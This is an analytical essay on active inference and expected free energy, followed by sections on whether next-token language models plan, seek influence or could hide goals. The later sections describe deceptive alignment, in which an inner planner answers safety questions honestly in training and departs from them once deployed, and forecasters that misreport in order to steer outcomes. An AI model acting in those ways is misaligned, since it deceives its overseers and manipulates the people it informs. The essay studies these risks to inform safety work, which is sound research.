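Klein's example of contaminated water therefore doesn't require a special rule for learning values, as long as the agent has a fixed C. Much of what looks like acquiring a new taste may work the same way. A person who dislikes a dish after one bite could have lasting flavour preferences and have learned which flavours the dish contains.

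Fasting is harder to explain from inborn preferences. A theorist could derive it from an inborn preference for other people's approval, but some people keep a fast when nobody would know if they broke it. They seem to have come to value the fast itself. If so, C, the model's preferences over observations, must change during a lifetime. Counting past observations can't fully explain that change, because people who begin a fast have usually spent their lives eating.

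Some proponents of the free energy principle take it to imply that goals and desires don't really exist, so one could still appeal to it to defend a simpler account without desires. Junker and colleagues answer that, on the "as if" reading, the principle leaves open what mechanisms a system uses, and desires may be among them.

So Junker and colleagues are right that a complete theory needs a state that functions as a desire, but they have a weaker case that it needs a second learning rule for most of what people learn to want. Neither half of the dilemma makes predictive processing false, but the dilemma does limit what prediction error can explain, because error corrects A and B, while in the standard models the modeller sets the preferences in C. An agent that learned only by correcting its predictions could learn exactly which actions lead to food and which to darkness, and still have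 no reason to choose one over the other.

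## Expected free energy and the drive to explore

An agent that learns only by correcting its predictions might still have a reason to leave the dark room and find out what lies outside. Seth, Millidge and colleagues made this argument in *Curious Inferences*, their 2020 reply to Sun and Firestone. To keep prediction error low over a long period, an agent needs to know how its world works, so it should accept more error while it explores in return for less later.

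Sun and Firestone had anticipated this, objecting that people also leave dark rooms for things that bring no practical benefit even in the long run, such as riding rollercoasters and reading poetry. Seth and colleagues answer that an agent's actions change its own future, so it has to reduce its uncertainty about where they lead. They concede that this may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. They regard the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable models, for example of where people move their eyes, and not as a testable hypothesis itself.

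However, this argument has a gap. Ignorance of the outside world causes prediction error only if the agent goes outside. An agent that can stay in the dark room forever will predict everything it senses, so learning about the outside would not lower its error further. Long-run error gives it a reason to explore only if it expects to leave anyway, or if it measures error against a standard that the dark room doesn't meet. Seth and colleagues fill this gap mathematically by saying that, over long periods, agents minimize expected free energy, a score for plans that includes a reward for information.

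### How the score works

A policy, written π, is a sequence of actions. For each policy, the agent uses its generative model to predict the hidden states s and the observations o that would follow. Its prediction of the hidden states before it makes the new observation is q(s|π), and its belief after observing o would be q(s|o,π). C(o) is the probability that its preferred outcomes give to o. The agent also has a biased model, p\*(o,s), which describes the future as if it were going to get what it prefers. For a single time step, the expected free energy is

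G(π) = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p\*(o,s)]

where E is the average over the states and observations that the agent predicts under π.

The standard derivation assumes that the biased model takes the probabilities of observations from the agent's preferences, but infers states from observations just as the agent does. Then p\*(o,s) = C(o) × q(s|o,π), and the score splits in two:

G(π) = E[−ln C(o)] − E[ln q(s|o,π) − ln q(s|π)]

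The first term is the expected surprisal of the outcomes under the agent's preferences, which is low if the policy leads to what the agent prefers. The second is the expected information gain, the average divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before the observation. This second term is subtracted, so the more the agent expects to learn from a policy, the lower and therefore better its score.

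Suppose an agent is in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of one arm, and it thinks left and right are equally likely. Before it chooses an arm, it can look at one of two arrows. One, the cue, always points to the food. The other points left or right at random. The agent's preferred distribution over outcomes assigns a probability of 0.8 to food, 0.1 to an empty arm, and 0.05 each to an arrow pointing left and an arrow pointing right.

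The agent's observation will have a surprisal of 3.00 nats under its preferences whichever arrow it looks at. The cue would raise the agent's probability for one of the arms from 0.5 to 1, an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The random arrow would provide no information gain. G is therefore 2.30 for the cue and 3.00 for the random arrow.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, sets out how such an agent gets from scores to actions:

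1. The agent infers the current state of the world from its observations so far, by minimizing variational free energy. In the maze, this leaves it with even odds on the two arms.
2. For each policy, it runs its model forward to predict the states and observations at each time step.
3. It scores each time step and adds up the scores.
4. It gives each policy a probability proportional to e^−G. (Full versions also take account of habits and of how well each policy fits the observations so far.)
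5. It draws its next action from these probabilities, makes a new observation and starts again.

e^−G is 0.10 for the cue and 0.05 for the random arrow, so the agent looks at the cue two times out of three. Many models add a parameter that controls how strongly the agent favors the option with the lower G.

The proponents' own recent account is similar. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) say that planning arises when the agent has a prior belief that it will follow policies with low expected free energy. They also extend the information gain beyond hidden states to the model's parameters and structure. In their simulations, an agent has to discover the rule for making correct choices among three balls, but it can see a ball's colour only by looking at it. The agent looks wherever it expects to rule out the most candidate rules.

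The usual justification for this prior belief is consistency. An agent that always minimizes free energy would contradict itself if it expected to choose policies that raise its free energy, so it must expect to minimize free energy in the future too. This argument works only if G is the free energy of the future.

### The free energy of the future

Millidge and colleagues argue that it isn't. Variational free energy uses the agent's guess about hidden causes after it has made an observation. To extend this to the future, they keep that guess and average over the observations that a policy might bring. They call the result the free energy of the future, or FEF:

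FEF(π) = E[ln q(s|o,π) − ln p\*(o,s)]

G(π) = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p\*(o,s)]

The two formulas differ only in their first term, which uses the agent's belief after the observation in the FEF and its belief before the observation in G. Expected free energy, G, therefore equals the FEF minus the information gain. Looking ahead does not require this subtraction, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that the reward for information is there "by construction".

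Like variational free energy, the FEF is an upper bound on surprisal, in this case the expected surprisal under the agent's preferences. G is usually smaller than that surprisal, as it is for the cue, where G is 2.30 nats and the surprisal is 3.00. An agent can therefore lower G by learning more, without getting any closer to what it prefers. (If the agent's inferences are poor enough, G can be the larger of the two.)

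According to Millidge and colleagues, an agent that minimized the FEF would pursue its preferences while exploring as little as possible. In the maze, whether this holds depends on which biased model is used. The standard version infers the food's location from the arrow, as the agent does. But one could instead use a biased model in which each reading of an arrow has a probability of 0.05 wherever the food is. Learning from the cue then moves the agent's beliefs away from the biased model, which increases the FEF.

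| Biased model | Score | Cue | Random arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the food's location from the cue | Expected free energy | 2.30 | 3.00 |
| Infers the food's location from the cue | Free energy of the future | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Treats arrows as unrelated to the food | Expected free energy | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Treats arrows as unrelated to the food | Free energy of the future | 3.69 | 3.00 |

An agent that minimizes the FEF is indifferent between the arrows with the standard biased model, and avoids the cue with the other model. So Millidge and colleagues overstate a little when they say that the FEF discourages exploration, since sometimes it only fails to encourage it. But their main point holds, because the FEF doesn't give the agent a reason to look at the cue with either model.

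Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley also wrote the reply to Sun and Firestone, with a fourth author. The reply cites their paper, but the four say that the terms that promote exploration "arise naturally" from the mathematics and that nobody had to add them. That claim is hard to reconcile with the paper. They do say that expected free energy can take several forms, and that experiments could show which form fits behaviour best. However, their answer to the dark room problem depends on a form that rewards information.

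### A proposed replacement

Millidge and colleagues also suggest a different objective, the free energy of the expected future. The agent minimizes the divergence between the future it predicts and the future it wants, D(q(o,s|π) ‖ p\*(o,s)). This is easier to motivate than G because it describes an agent trying to bring about what it wants. The agent predicts with an accurate model and represents its goals with a biased copy. Once the agent has made an observation, the objective becomes ordinary variational free energy, so the same quantity could govern both perception and planning.

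They split this objective into a term for preferred outcomes minus the same information gain as in G, and conclude that agents using it would explore in the same way. This does not hold in the maze. The replacement equals G minus the entropy that observations still have once the state is known. That entropy is zero for the cue and 0.69 nats for the random arrow, so both arrows score 2.30 and the agent has no preference between them.

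The tie doesn't depend on the numbers in this example. With the standard biased model, q(s|o,π) appears on both sides of the divergence and cancels, leaving D(q(o|π) ‖ C(o)). This divergence compares predicted observations with preferred ones and doesn't reward gaining information. The replacement has a clearer rationale than G, but over a single step it loses the drive to explore that it was supposed to preserve.

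### Later attempts to justify the score

Researchers write expected free energy in four ways, which Champion, Bowman and colleagues tried to derive from a single definition in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. Two of the formulas express preferences over observations. One is the split into preferred outcomes and information gain. The other adds risk, the divergence between predicted and preferred observations, to ambiguity, the entropy of the observations once the state is known. In the maze, the cue and the random arrow both have a risk of 2.30 nats. Ambiguity is zero for the cue and 0.69 nats for the random arrow, so the totals match the earlier ones. The other two formulas express preferences over hidden states.

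Champion and colleagues show that the two observation formulas always agree with each other, as do the two state formulas, and that the observation formulas never give a higher score than the state formulas. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences and its predictions share the same link between states and observations, which limits what the agent can prefer. Suppose a light is on 60% of the time in one state of the world and 40% of the time in the only other state. No mixture of the two states keeps the light on 80% of the time, so the agent can't consistently prefer that.

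Champion and colleagues also looked for a justification of each definition, and found no rigorous one for the observation formulas, which include the one with the information gain. The textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston derives the state formulas from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states. An argument for minimizing the higher score doesn't justify minimizing the lower one.

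A derivation from physics by Friston's group makes all four formulas agree, but only for systems with almost no random fluctuations. Ambiguity is close to zero everywhere in such systems, so it can't affect what they do. Champion and colleagues quote the group's explanation that in applications "the ambiguity term is retained" to make the agent seek out unambiguous situations. This is a reasonable design choice, but it means modellers keep the term for the behaviour it produces.

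*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* finds two approximations in the standard derivation. The first is that the agent's belief about the hidden state is the same before and after an observation. The second replaces the model's inference from observations to states with the agent's own. Together they make states and observations independent, so the information gain would be zero. In the maze, this amounts to assuming that the cue gives the agent no information while also assigning the cue an information gain of 0.69 nats.

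Without these approximations, the paper arrives at the same formula as the FEF. It shows that this formula equals a divergence between predicted states and the states in the agent's model, plus the entropy of the predicted observations. The paper proposes minimizing only the divergence, for both perception and action, and derives update rules that lower it at every step. This objective has the same form as Millidge and colleagues' replacement. According to the paper, minimizing it should generally increase information gain, but this is not guaranteed. The paper assumes, without deriving it from anything more basic, that the divergence is the right way to judge predictions. When the agent plans, its goals come from a preferred distribution over states.

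*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) proves that an agent can plan by expected free energy while minimizing only an ordinary variational free energy, provided its model contains three extra "epistemic priors". The first raises the probability of plans that could lead to many different states, the second raises the probability of states whose observations are predictable, and the third raises the probability of observations that would teach the agent about something it doesn't know. The variational free energy then equals the average expected free energy of the agent's plans, plus a penalty for changing its beliefs.

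Nuijten and colleagues say that they constructed the priors to give this result. Their proof therefore shows that a modeller can write curiosity as a prior belief, much as one can turn any finite list of rewards into a probability distribution. It doesn't show that a system without those priors would become curious.

Their experiments support the same point. In a maze much like the one above, an agent with the epistemic priors visited the cue in all 200 episodes and always found the reward. Two agents without the priors never visited the cue and chose the correct arm 48% and 52% of the time. In another test, agents with a narrow field of view had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent with the priors succeeded 89% of the time, and so did one of the agents without them. The key and the door came into view as the agents moved around, so the agents didn't need a special reason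 to look for information.

Nuijten and colleagues conclude that the epistemic priors are necessary for this kind of exploration. That holds for the agents they compared, but those agents' plans either fixed each move in advance or made it depend only on the agent's location. The agents could not plan to read the cue and then go where it pointed, so without the priors the cue had no value.

Even expected free energy has this limitation if the agent scores only fixed sequences of actions. In a maze where moves could go wrong, such an agent visited the cue in only 66% of episodes, while the agent with the epistemic priors visited it every time. So did an agent using "sophisticated inference", a method in which the agent also predicts how its beliefs will change.

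### Exploring for the sake of food

An agent that can plan to act on what it reads doesn't need a reward for information. Suppose the agent in the maze can skip the arrows and enter an arm at once, but must then stay there. If it guesses, its surprisal under its preferences averages 1.26 nats per time step, because it is equally likely to end up with the food or in an empty arm. If it reads the arrows first, its surprisal is 3.00 nats for one step and then 0.22 nats for each step with the food.

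| Time steps | Guess an arm | Look at the cue first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.53 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 3.79 | 3.44 |
| 10 | 12.63 | 5.00 |

When planning three or more steps ahead, looking at the cue gives the lower total. So Seth and colleagues are right that planning further ahead can make exploration worthwhile, even when the score leaves out information gain. Millidge and colleagues also suspect that a fully optimal account of exploration needs models that connect one time step to the next, whereas their own analysis treated time steps separately.

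But this agent looks at the cue only because it prefers food to an empty arm. If its preferences gave both outcomes the same probability, looking at the cue would waste a time step. This kind of exploration can't explain why an agent without preferences would leave the dark room.

### Curiosity without preferences

To see what prediction contributes by itself, suppose the agent has no separate preferences and C(o) is the probability it predicts for o under each policy. Its expected surprisal is then the entropy of its predicted observations, which is 0.69 nats for either arrow. Subtracting the information gain gives a score of 0 for the cue and 0.69 for the random arrow, so the agent still prefers the cue.

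However, a blank wall also scores 0, because the agent can predict it perfectly and has nothing to learn from it. No policy can do better, since an observation cannot provide more information than its own entropy. An agent that judges plans only by its own predictions therefore gains nothing by leaving the dark room, even if its designers reward it for information.

Some versions of the theory come close to this. Kiefer points out that the preferences can come from the same generative model that makes the predictions, with the agent's actions averaged out. In that case, an agent that usually stayed in the dark would prefer darkness.

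The result changes if C gives every observation the same probability. Expected surprisal is then the same for every policy, so policies differ only in how much information they are expected to provide, and the agent leaves the dark room to look at the cue. It makes the same predictions as before but judges them by a different standard. Equal preference for all observations is as much a modeller's choice as a preference for food.

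Other objectives can also produce exploration. Kiefer compares active inference with the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards agents for taking improbable actions and reaching improbable states. In simulations, these agents explored aggressively but also behaved as if they had goals. Kiefer suggests they did so because they must avoid states such as death, where few further actions are possible. Rewarding surprisal is nearly the opposite of minimizing prediction error, and these agents need no preferred outcomes to stay out of the dark room.

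An agent can't seek out the cue unless it can predict that the cue will be informative. But the same predictions led the agent to seek the cue, ignore it or avoid it, depending on its objective. The drive to explore comes from that objective. In active inference, it comes from information gain or from preferences that exploring helps to satisfy. Information gain runs out as the agent learns about its surroundings, and from then on only its preferred outcomes can give it a reason to stay out of a dark room.

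## Language models trained to predict fixed text

A next-token predictor, or base model, is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a fixed corpus. Its training objective includes no preferred outcomes and no reward for gaining information. Chatbots start as base models, and their developers then train them further, partly with rewards.

### What the training changes

Developers collect a large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training then repeats four steps:

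1. The model processes a passage from the corpus. At each position, it uses the tokens so far to give a probability to every token that could come next.
2. The training program computes the surprisal of the token that actually comes next.
3. It calculates the gradient, which is how much the average surprisal would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly.
4. It moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the average.

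The quantity that falls is the log loss,

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ ln Q(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where θ stands for the parameters, N for the number of tokens, and Q for the probability that the model gave to the token x_t. Suppose a passage reads "the hallway light is on" and the model gives "on" a probability of 0.7. The update then raises the probability of "on" in similar passages. If the model had given "off" the higher probability, the next position would still have shown it the word "on", because the corpus always supplies the real text. This practice is known as teacher forcing.

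Now suppose that the text did depend on the model. With P for the frequencies of different texts, the gradient of the expected loss would have two parts:

∇L = −Σ P(x) ∇ln Q(x) − Σ ∇P(x) ln Q(x)

The first part of the gradient improves the predictions for the text as it is, while the second changes the text to match the predictions. In a fixed corpus, the text distribution P doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so ∇P is zero and so is the second part.

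In the hallway example, the light is on half the time and the model forecasts 70%. Raising the forecast by one percentage point increases the loss by about 0.0095 nats if the residents' behavior stays the same. If they responded by leaving the light on one percentage point more often, that change would reduce the loss by 0.0085 nats. Training on old records of the hallway includes only the first effect, so the model's forecast falls to 50%.

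### Planning ahead inside a text

The loss adds up the surprisal at every position. In transformers, the standard design for language models, later positions can use intermediate results stored at earlier ones. The gradient therefore includes the effect of early computations on later predictions, so training can favor early computations that help predict later tokens.

Researchers had found information about future tokens inside language models. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) compared two explanations for this in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* A model might compute things it doesn't need yet because they will be useful later (pre-caching), or the computations that best predict the next token might also happen to help predict later ones (breadcrumbs). To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" models without the part of the gradient that runs from later predictions back to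 earlier computations.

In an artificial task, models sometimes had to add the sines of the last ten numbers they had received, which was too much to do in one step. Even when only 1% of positions required the sum, an ordinary model learned to compute each sine in advance. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

The result was different on real text. A small model with the GPT-2 design had a loss of 3.28 nats after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training, while a version that could use only the current token had a loss of 5.33. Myopic training thus kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. However, Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*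 (2026) also supports breadcrumbs. In Gemma 2, the features produced by pre-caching contributed less to predicting tokens up to five places ahead than the features that directly helped predict the next token.

How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on text from an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths prepared much further ahead.

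To look for longer plans in rhyming poetry, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Its internal activity represented "rabbit" before it wrote that line, and when the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models. Changing a model's internal activity at a single token near the end of the first line, to push it toward another rhyme, changed the rhyme of the second line and often the words leading up to it. They also removed the first line and the final rhyming word, then asked the model to complete the rest. It supplied the original rhyme more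 often than chance, so the words before the rhyme had already made it more likely. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

Language models probably do not all plan their rhymes ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could decode the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in three families of models, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. The others kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with. In those models, pushing the activity at that word toward another sound could change the rhyme without changing any plan.

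*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for planning. A plan must cause the model both to produce a later word and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, in a sentence about someone who handles financial records, a model that plans to say "accountant" has to write "an" first. Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did this reliably, and the smallest always chose "a". Switching off the internal features that represented the planned word led to more mistakes on "an", and amplifying those features corrected many mistakes.

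In couplets, steering the larger Qwen-3 models toward a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary rhyming. But the lines they wrote under steering did not lead to the new rhyme any better than their original lines did. So there is good evidence that language models plan a few words ahead, but weaker evidence that most of the models tested plan whole lines. Since planning increased with size, the much larger models of 2026 probably plan further ahead.

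None of this planning requires a model to influence its own training data, because the poet finished the poem before training began. Representing "rabbit" in advance helps the model only because the poet was heading for that rhyme. Training never rewards the model for picking a rhyme that would make the rest of the poem easier to predict. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to plan, because the corpus supplies "an" whether or not the model chose it. Models that must continue from their own earlier outputs, as in reward training, may face more pressure to plan.

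When a base model generates text, its plans shape the passage it is writing. The experiments are evidence only of this kind of plan, such as planning to end a line with "rabbit", which is very different from planning to make readers write about rabbits so that a later corpus becomes more predictable.

### Predicting agents without being one

People in the corpus argue, lie and pursue goals, so a system has to model them to predict the text well. According to the simulator view, which AI alignment researchers developed, a language model simulates the processes that produce text. On this view, the model may simulate characters that are agents without being an agent itself.

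This fits the training objective well, since a model lowers its loss by predicting what a scheming character would say, whether or not the scheme succeeds. It is less reassuring once the model is in use, because the model can cause harm without having a goal of its own. If someone connects a base model to an email account and asks it to continue a story about a blackmailer, the emails will reach real people.

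Giovanni Pezzulo, a co-author of the main textbook on active inference, and his colleagues also regard language models as passive, but for a different reason. They argue that animals learn their generative models by acting and predicting what will happen, which grounds their knowledge in their senses and gives them a feeling that things matter. Language models instead learn from text that others have written. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) report this argument and reply that the difference may mostly disappear as models get faster feedback from their actions.

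### Atypical active inference agents

Kulveit and colleagues think language models already have most of what active inference requires. Training improves a model's generative model by reducing prediction error, which corresponds to perception. The model's outputs are its actions, and they enter the world of text when people publish them, follow the model's plans, feed its output into other software or adopt its ideas. The model lacks a way to perceive the results, because developers train new base models only occasionally, and little of what earlier models caused had reached the training data when Kulveit and colleagues wrote.

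They list three ways in which this gap could close, from the slowest feedback to the fastest:

- Text that a model wrote ends up in the corpus for the next model.
- Developers fine-tune later versions on conversations with users.
- A model keeps learning from its own outputs and users' replies while in use.

*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an earlier blog post with many of the same ideas, adds faster memory, for example through internet access.

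In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, the podcast host Daniel Filan objected that a language model already adds each token it produces to its own input, so the loop seems to be closed. Kulveit agreed that it is closed while the model runs, but said that this doesn't feed into training, where the model acquires most of its knowledge. He compared the model's situation to having only a short-term memory.

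Kulveit and colleagues predict that models with a closed loop would become more self-aware and learn to change the world to match their predictions. They illustrate the first point with a person who sees a building only through dozens of security cameras. She could find herself on the screens by her hair colour, but she would find herself much faster by waving.

They expect prediction error alone to produce a drive to change the world, even if nobody tries to make the models more like agents. In the blog post's example, a model produces an excellent explanation of a mathematical formula, and many people learn it and repeat it in papers and blogs. The next training run then reinforces whatever computation produces that explanation. Training would therefore select computations that had made the world's text more like what they produce. According to the post, this doesn't require a model to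 want anything.

### Whether successive runs select for influence

The mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't favour influence in the way the prediction requires. In the second run, the explanation is part of the corpus, so training would reinforce the same computation just as strongly if a schoolteacher had written the explanation instead of a model. The gradient doesn't depend on how the second model's outputs will affect a third corpus.

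A series of runs can nevertheless favour outputs because of their effects. Suppose writers use two explanations, A and B, equally often, so the first model produces each half the time. Readers copy A three times as often as B. If the next corpus contained only these copies, A would make up 75% of it, and the next model would produce A 75% of the time. Two rounds later, A would be at 96%, and the average surprisal of which explanation comes next would have fallen from 0.693 to 0.154 nats. (The effect is much weaker if people keep writing for themselves. If copies made up only a tenth of each corpus, A would settle at about 53%.)

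This is selection on consequences, since A became more common because of what readers did with it, much as proverbs and jokes spread. But the process selects for being copied, and surprisal falls as a side effect. If readers preferred whichever explanation they had seen less often, the same process would keep the text varied and surprisal high, and nothing in the training would counteract that.

The series also passes on only what appears in the text. The second model learns explanation A, but it inherits a tendency to look for explanations that people will copy only if that tendency leaves a pattern in the corpus that helps with prediction. By contrast, the engineer who bred a thousand hallway predictors copied the predictors themselves, including anything inside them that lowered their error by steering residents.

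Fine-tuning and continuous learning are closer to the engineer's case because they keep the model's parameters, but an ordinary update still treats the latest text as given and leaves out the second part of the gradient. Training would reward influence if, for example, a company ran several versions of a model and kept whichever version best predicted the replies of its own users, because a version that made its users more predictable would have an advantage.

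For the model to reduce its error by acting, something would also have to stop it from revising its predictions instead. Kulveit told Filan that base models have no real equivalent of the fixed expectations that make an animal act, although later stages of training may fix some of a model's beliefs. He also said that without such expectations, an active inference system would by default make its environment more predictable. That follows if the system chooses actions to reduce its prediction error. A base model doesn't choose its outputs that way, and letting it observe their effects wouldn't by itself change that.

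Kulveit and colleagues are right that the passivity of language models depends partly on how people use and retrain them. But a feedback path is only one of the conditions for acting on the world, and they don't explain how it would produce the others.

### A predictor without a stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the worry that a capable enough system trained to minimize prediction error might learn to influence the world it is supposed to model. They accept that this could happen if developers used events after deployment as a training signal, for instance by choosing between versions according to their later errors. They try to base a safety guarantee on the absence of such selection.

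Bengio and colleagues propose that nothing in the objective, the updates or the choice between versions may depend on the consequences of releasing the predictor's answers. The predictor may learn to forecast those consequences, but training may not favour it for causing them. Consequences that people later observe can be included in a larger dataset for a new training run, which leaves open the slowest of the routes Kulveit and colleagues describe. Bengio and colleagues reply that manipulating future data isn't rewarded in the current run. That is correct, but it doesn't address what might spread over many runs.

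They also define the idea mathematically and call it consequence-invariance. Possible futures can be relabelled in a way that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart identically, so that training can't favour one of two equally likely futures.

In their example, a point moves left or right along a line, and the forecast influences which way it goes. Any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling. Cases like this, with several self-fulfilling forecasts, need separate treatment. The prior is symmetric between left and right, so if a consequence-invariant predictor favors a move right at position −1, it must favor a move left equally strongly at position 1. It therefore can't guide the point to position 3 from both −1 and 1, because that would require favoring a move right at both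 positions.

Bengio and colleagues note that the mirror symmetry doesn't prevent a predictor from guiding the point to zero, which is the same distance from both sides. The symmetry alone also doesn't rule out forecasting 75% "right" everywhere to the right of zero and 75% "left" everywhere to the left. Away from zero, this would lower the average surprisal from 0.693 to 0.562 nats by making the point more predictable. Other symmetries might exclude this forecast, but the example shows that a predictor can be neutral between left and right without being neutral between order and disorder.

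### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even if training gives a predictor no signal about the consequences of its answers, it could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, so Bengio and colleagues try to bound the probability of this. In their design, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. They call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the odds of the harm by more than a set limit even with the guardrail in place.

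The argument sorts predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. Let C be the most that training can multiply this share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If R were 1% and C were 200, the bound would be 2, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

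The proof is only a few lines long, and the result depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in training favors dangerous predictors, so training could concentrate on them only by accident. They expect R to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. For example, a mental health chatbot might harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They present this figure as an illustration and say the theorem doesn't assume independence.

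They also assume that the prior and the data do not favour harmful outcomes, and that a perfect predictor behind the same guardrail would be safe enough. Their argument does not cover misuse or harm from honest mistakes. They acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

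The argument also doesn't carry over directly to ordinary language models. A base model learns what people are likely to write, including their flattery, deception and wish to survive. Bengio and colleagues want a predictor that estimates whether statements are true. They would label most sources in its dataset as records of what someone said, so that "the Earth is flat" becomes evidence about the speaker rather than the Earth. They would also treat the truth of each claim as a hidden variable that helps explain why people made it. They don't start from an existing language model, and they haven't yet built the system that would label the data. Ordinary next-token training also uses a fixed dataset and doesn't reward a model for the consequences of its predictions, but it lacks these protections against imitation.

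### A goal that training did not ask for

Training scores only a model's predictions, and different internal mechanisms can produce the same ones. A network might contain a planner with its own goal, which predicts well because that keeps it in use until it has a chance to act. If it predicts the corpus as well as a network that only predicts, both have the same loss. Because the text is fixed, the gradient doesn't reward influencing it, but that doesn't remove the planner. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019 and called it deceptive alignment. It is the strongest objection to inferring safety from the training objective.

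It also undermines the chatbot illustration. Ten thousand errors are extremely improbable if each has a separate cause, but a single goal could cause them all. If one in a million predictors in some band had such a goal and could carry it out, R would be at least one in a million, however many errors the harm required.

We also can't learn much about R from the fact that random networks rarely have goals, because nearly all random networks predict terribly. The bound covers the extremely rare ones that predict well. A network that predicts people well probably has some machinery for representing plans, but we don't know how often that machinery would serve a goal of the network's own.

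Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous inner planner would have to depart from the honest answer on many safety questions, which would raise the loss. Perfect training would rule out such departures, but real training is imperfect, and the increase in loss can be tiny. If the planner gave false answers to one training question in a million, and each added 5 nats of loss, the average loss would rise by only 0.000005 nats. The design therefore requires training to give substantial weight to safety questions. This helps unless the planner can distinguish training questions from real ones, in which case it could answer honestly in training and avoid any increase in loss.

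They also want the predictor to output explanations of its answers, made of explicit statements whose probabilities people can check. This would expose some hidden reasoning, but they admit that a network might encode beliefs that never appear in words.

However, the objection concerns what training permits rather than what it encourages. A planner with its own goal uses parameters that could have improved the model's predictions, and its influence on the world never lowers the loss on a fixed corpus. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that even useful preparation for later tokens makes next-token prediction slightly worse. When a GPT-2 model could use all its computation for the next token because a second model supplied the stored results, its loss fell from 3.28 to 3.26 nats. A goal that contributed nothing to prediction would take up capacity without any compensating benefit, unless it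 came with machinery that the model needed anyway.

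## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can often influence the outcome it predicts, which a next-token predictor cannot do during training. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls forecasts with this influence performative. In its example, a bank thinks a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Performative predictions can also undermine themselves, as when drivers avoid a road because an app forecasts heavy traffic there. On LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, the page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* calls the two cases "self-fulfilling" and "self-refuting".

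### Stable and optimal forecasts

Suppose developers publish a model's probability p that an event will happen, and people's reactions make the event happen with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. Developers who don't know about this influence will notice only that the forecasts are off, and will retrain the model on the latest outcomes. If the first forecast is 0.3, the event happens 45% of the time, so the retrained model forecasts 0.45. The event then happens 52.5% of the time, and the next model forecasts 0.525. Each round halves the distance to 0.6, where the forecast matches the frequency.

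Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast like 0.6 performatively stable, because no other forecast would do better on the outcomes this one produces. Its expected squared error is 0.24, which is the average of (outcome − forecast)² with the outcome counted as 1 or 0.

A performatively optimal forecast has the lowest loss once its own effects are counted. In this example, the expected squared error of a forecast p is 0.3 − 0.1p, so it is lowest at p = 1. The event then happens 80% of the time, so the squared error is 0 in 80% of cases and 1 in the other 20%, an average of 0.20.

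So a forecaster that accounts for its influence predicts that the event is certain, although it will fail to happen one time in five. This false forecast raises the event's probability from 60% to 80%. Misreporting adds 0.04 to the squared error, but the more predictable outcome reduces it by 0.08.

The same thing happens with log loss, although no forecaster would report 1, because a single failure would make the loss infinite. The optimal forecast is about 0.82, which makes the event happen 71% of the time. Its expected loss is 0.638 nats, compared with 0.673 for the stable forecast.

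The difference comes from the two-part gradient described in the discussion of language models. Retraining uses only the part that fits the forecast to the outcomes as they are, and at 0.6 that part is zero. The part that comes from changing the outcomes would still push the forecast higher, but retraining leaves it out.

In the hallway example, acting lowered a system's error only if something kept its prediction fixed. A forecaster whose forecast itself influences the event doesn't need a fixed prediction. It can expect the event to happen 80% of the time, report 100%, and lower its error without believing anything false.

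The gap between the optimal forecast and the truth depends on how much influence the forecaster has. In the table below, the stable forecast is always 0.6, and only the influence varies.

| Rise in the event's probability per point of forecast | Optimal forecast | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.2400 |
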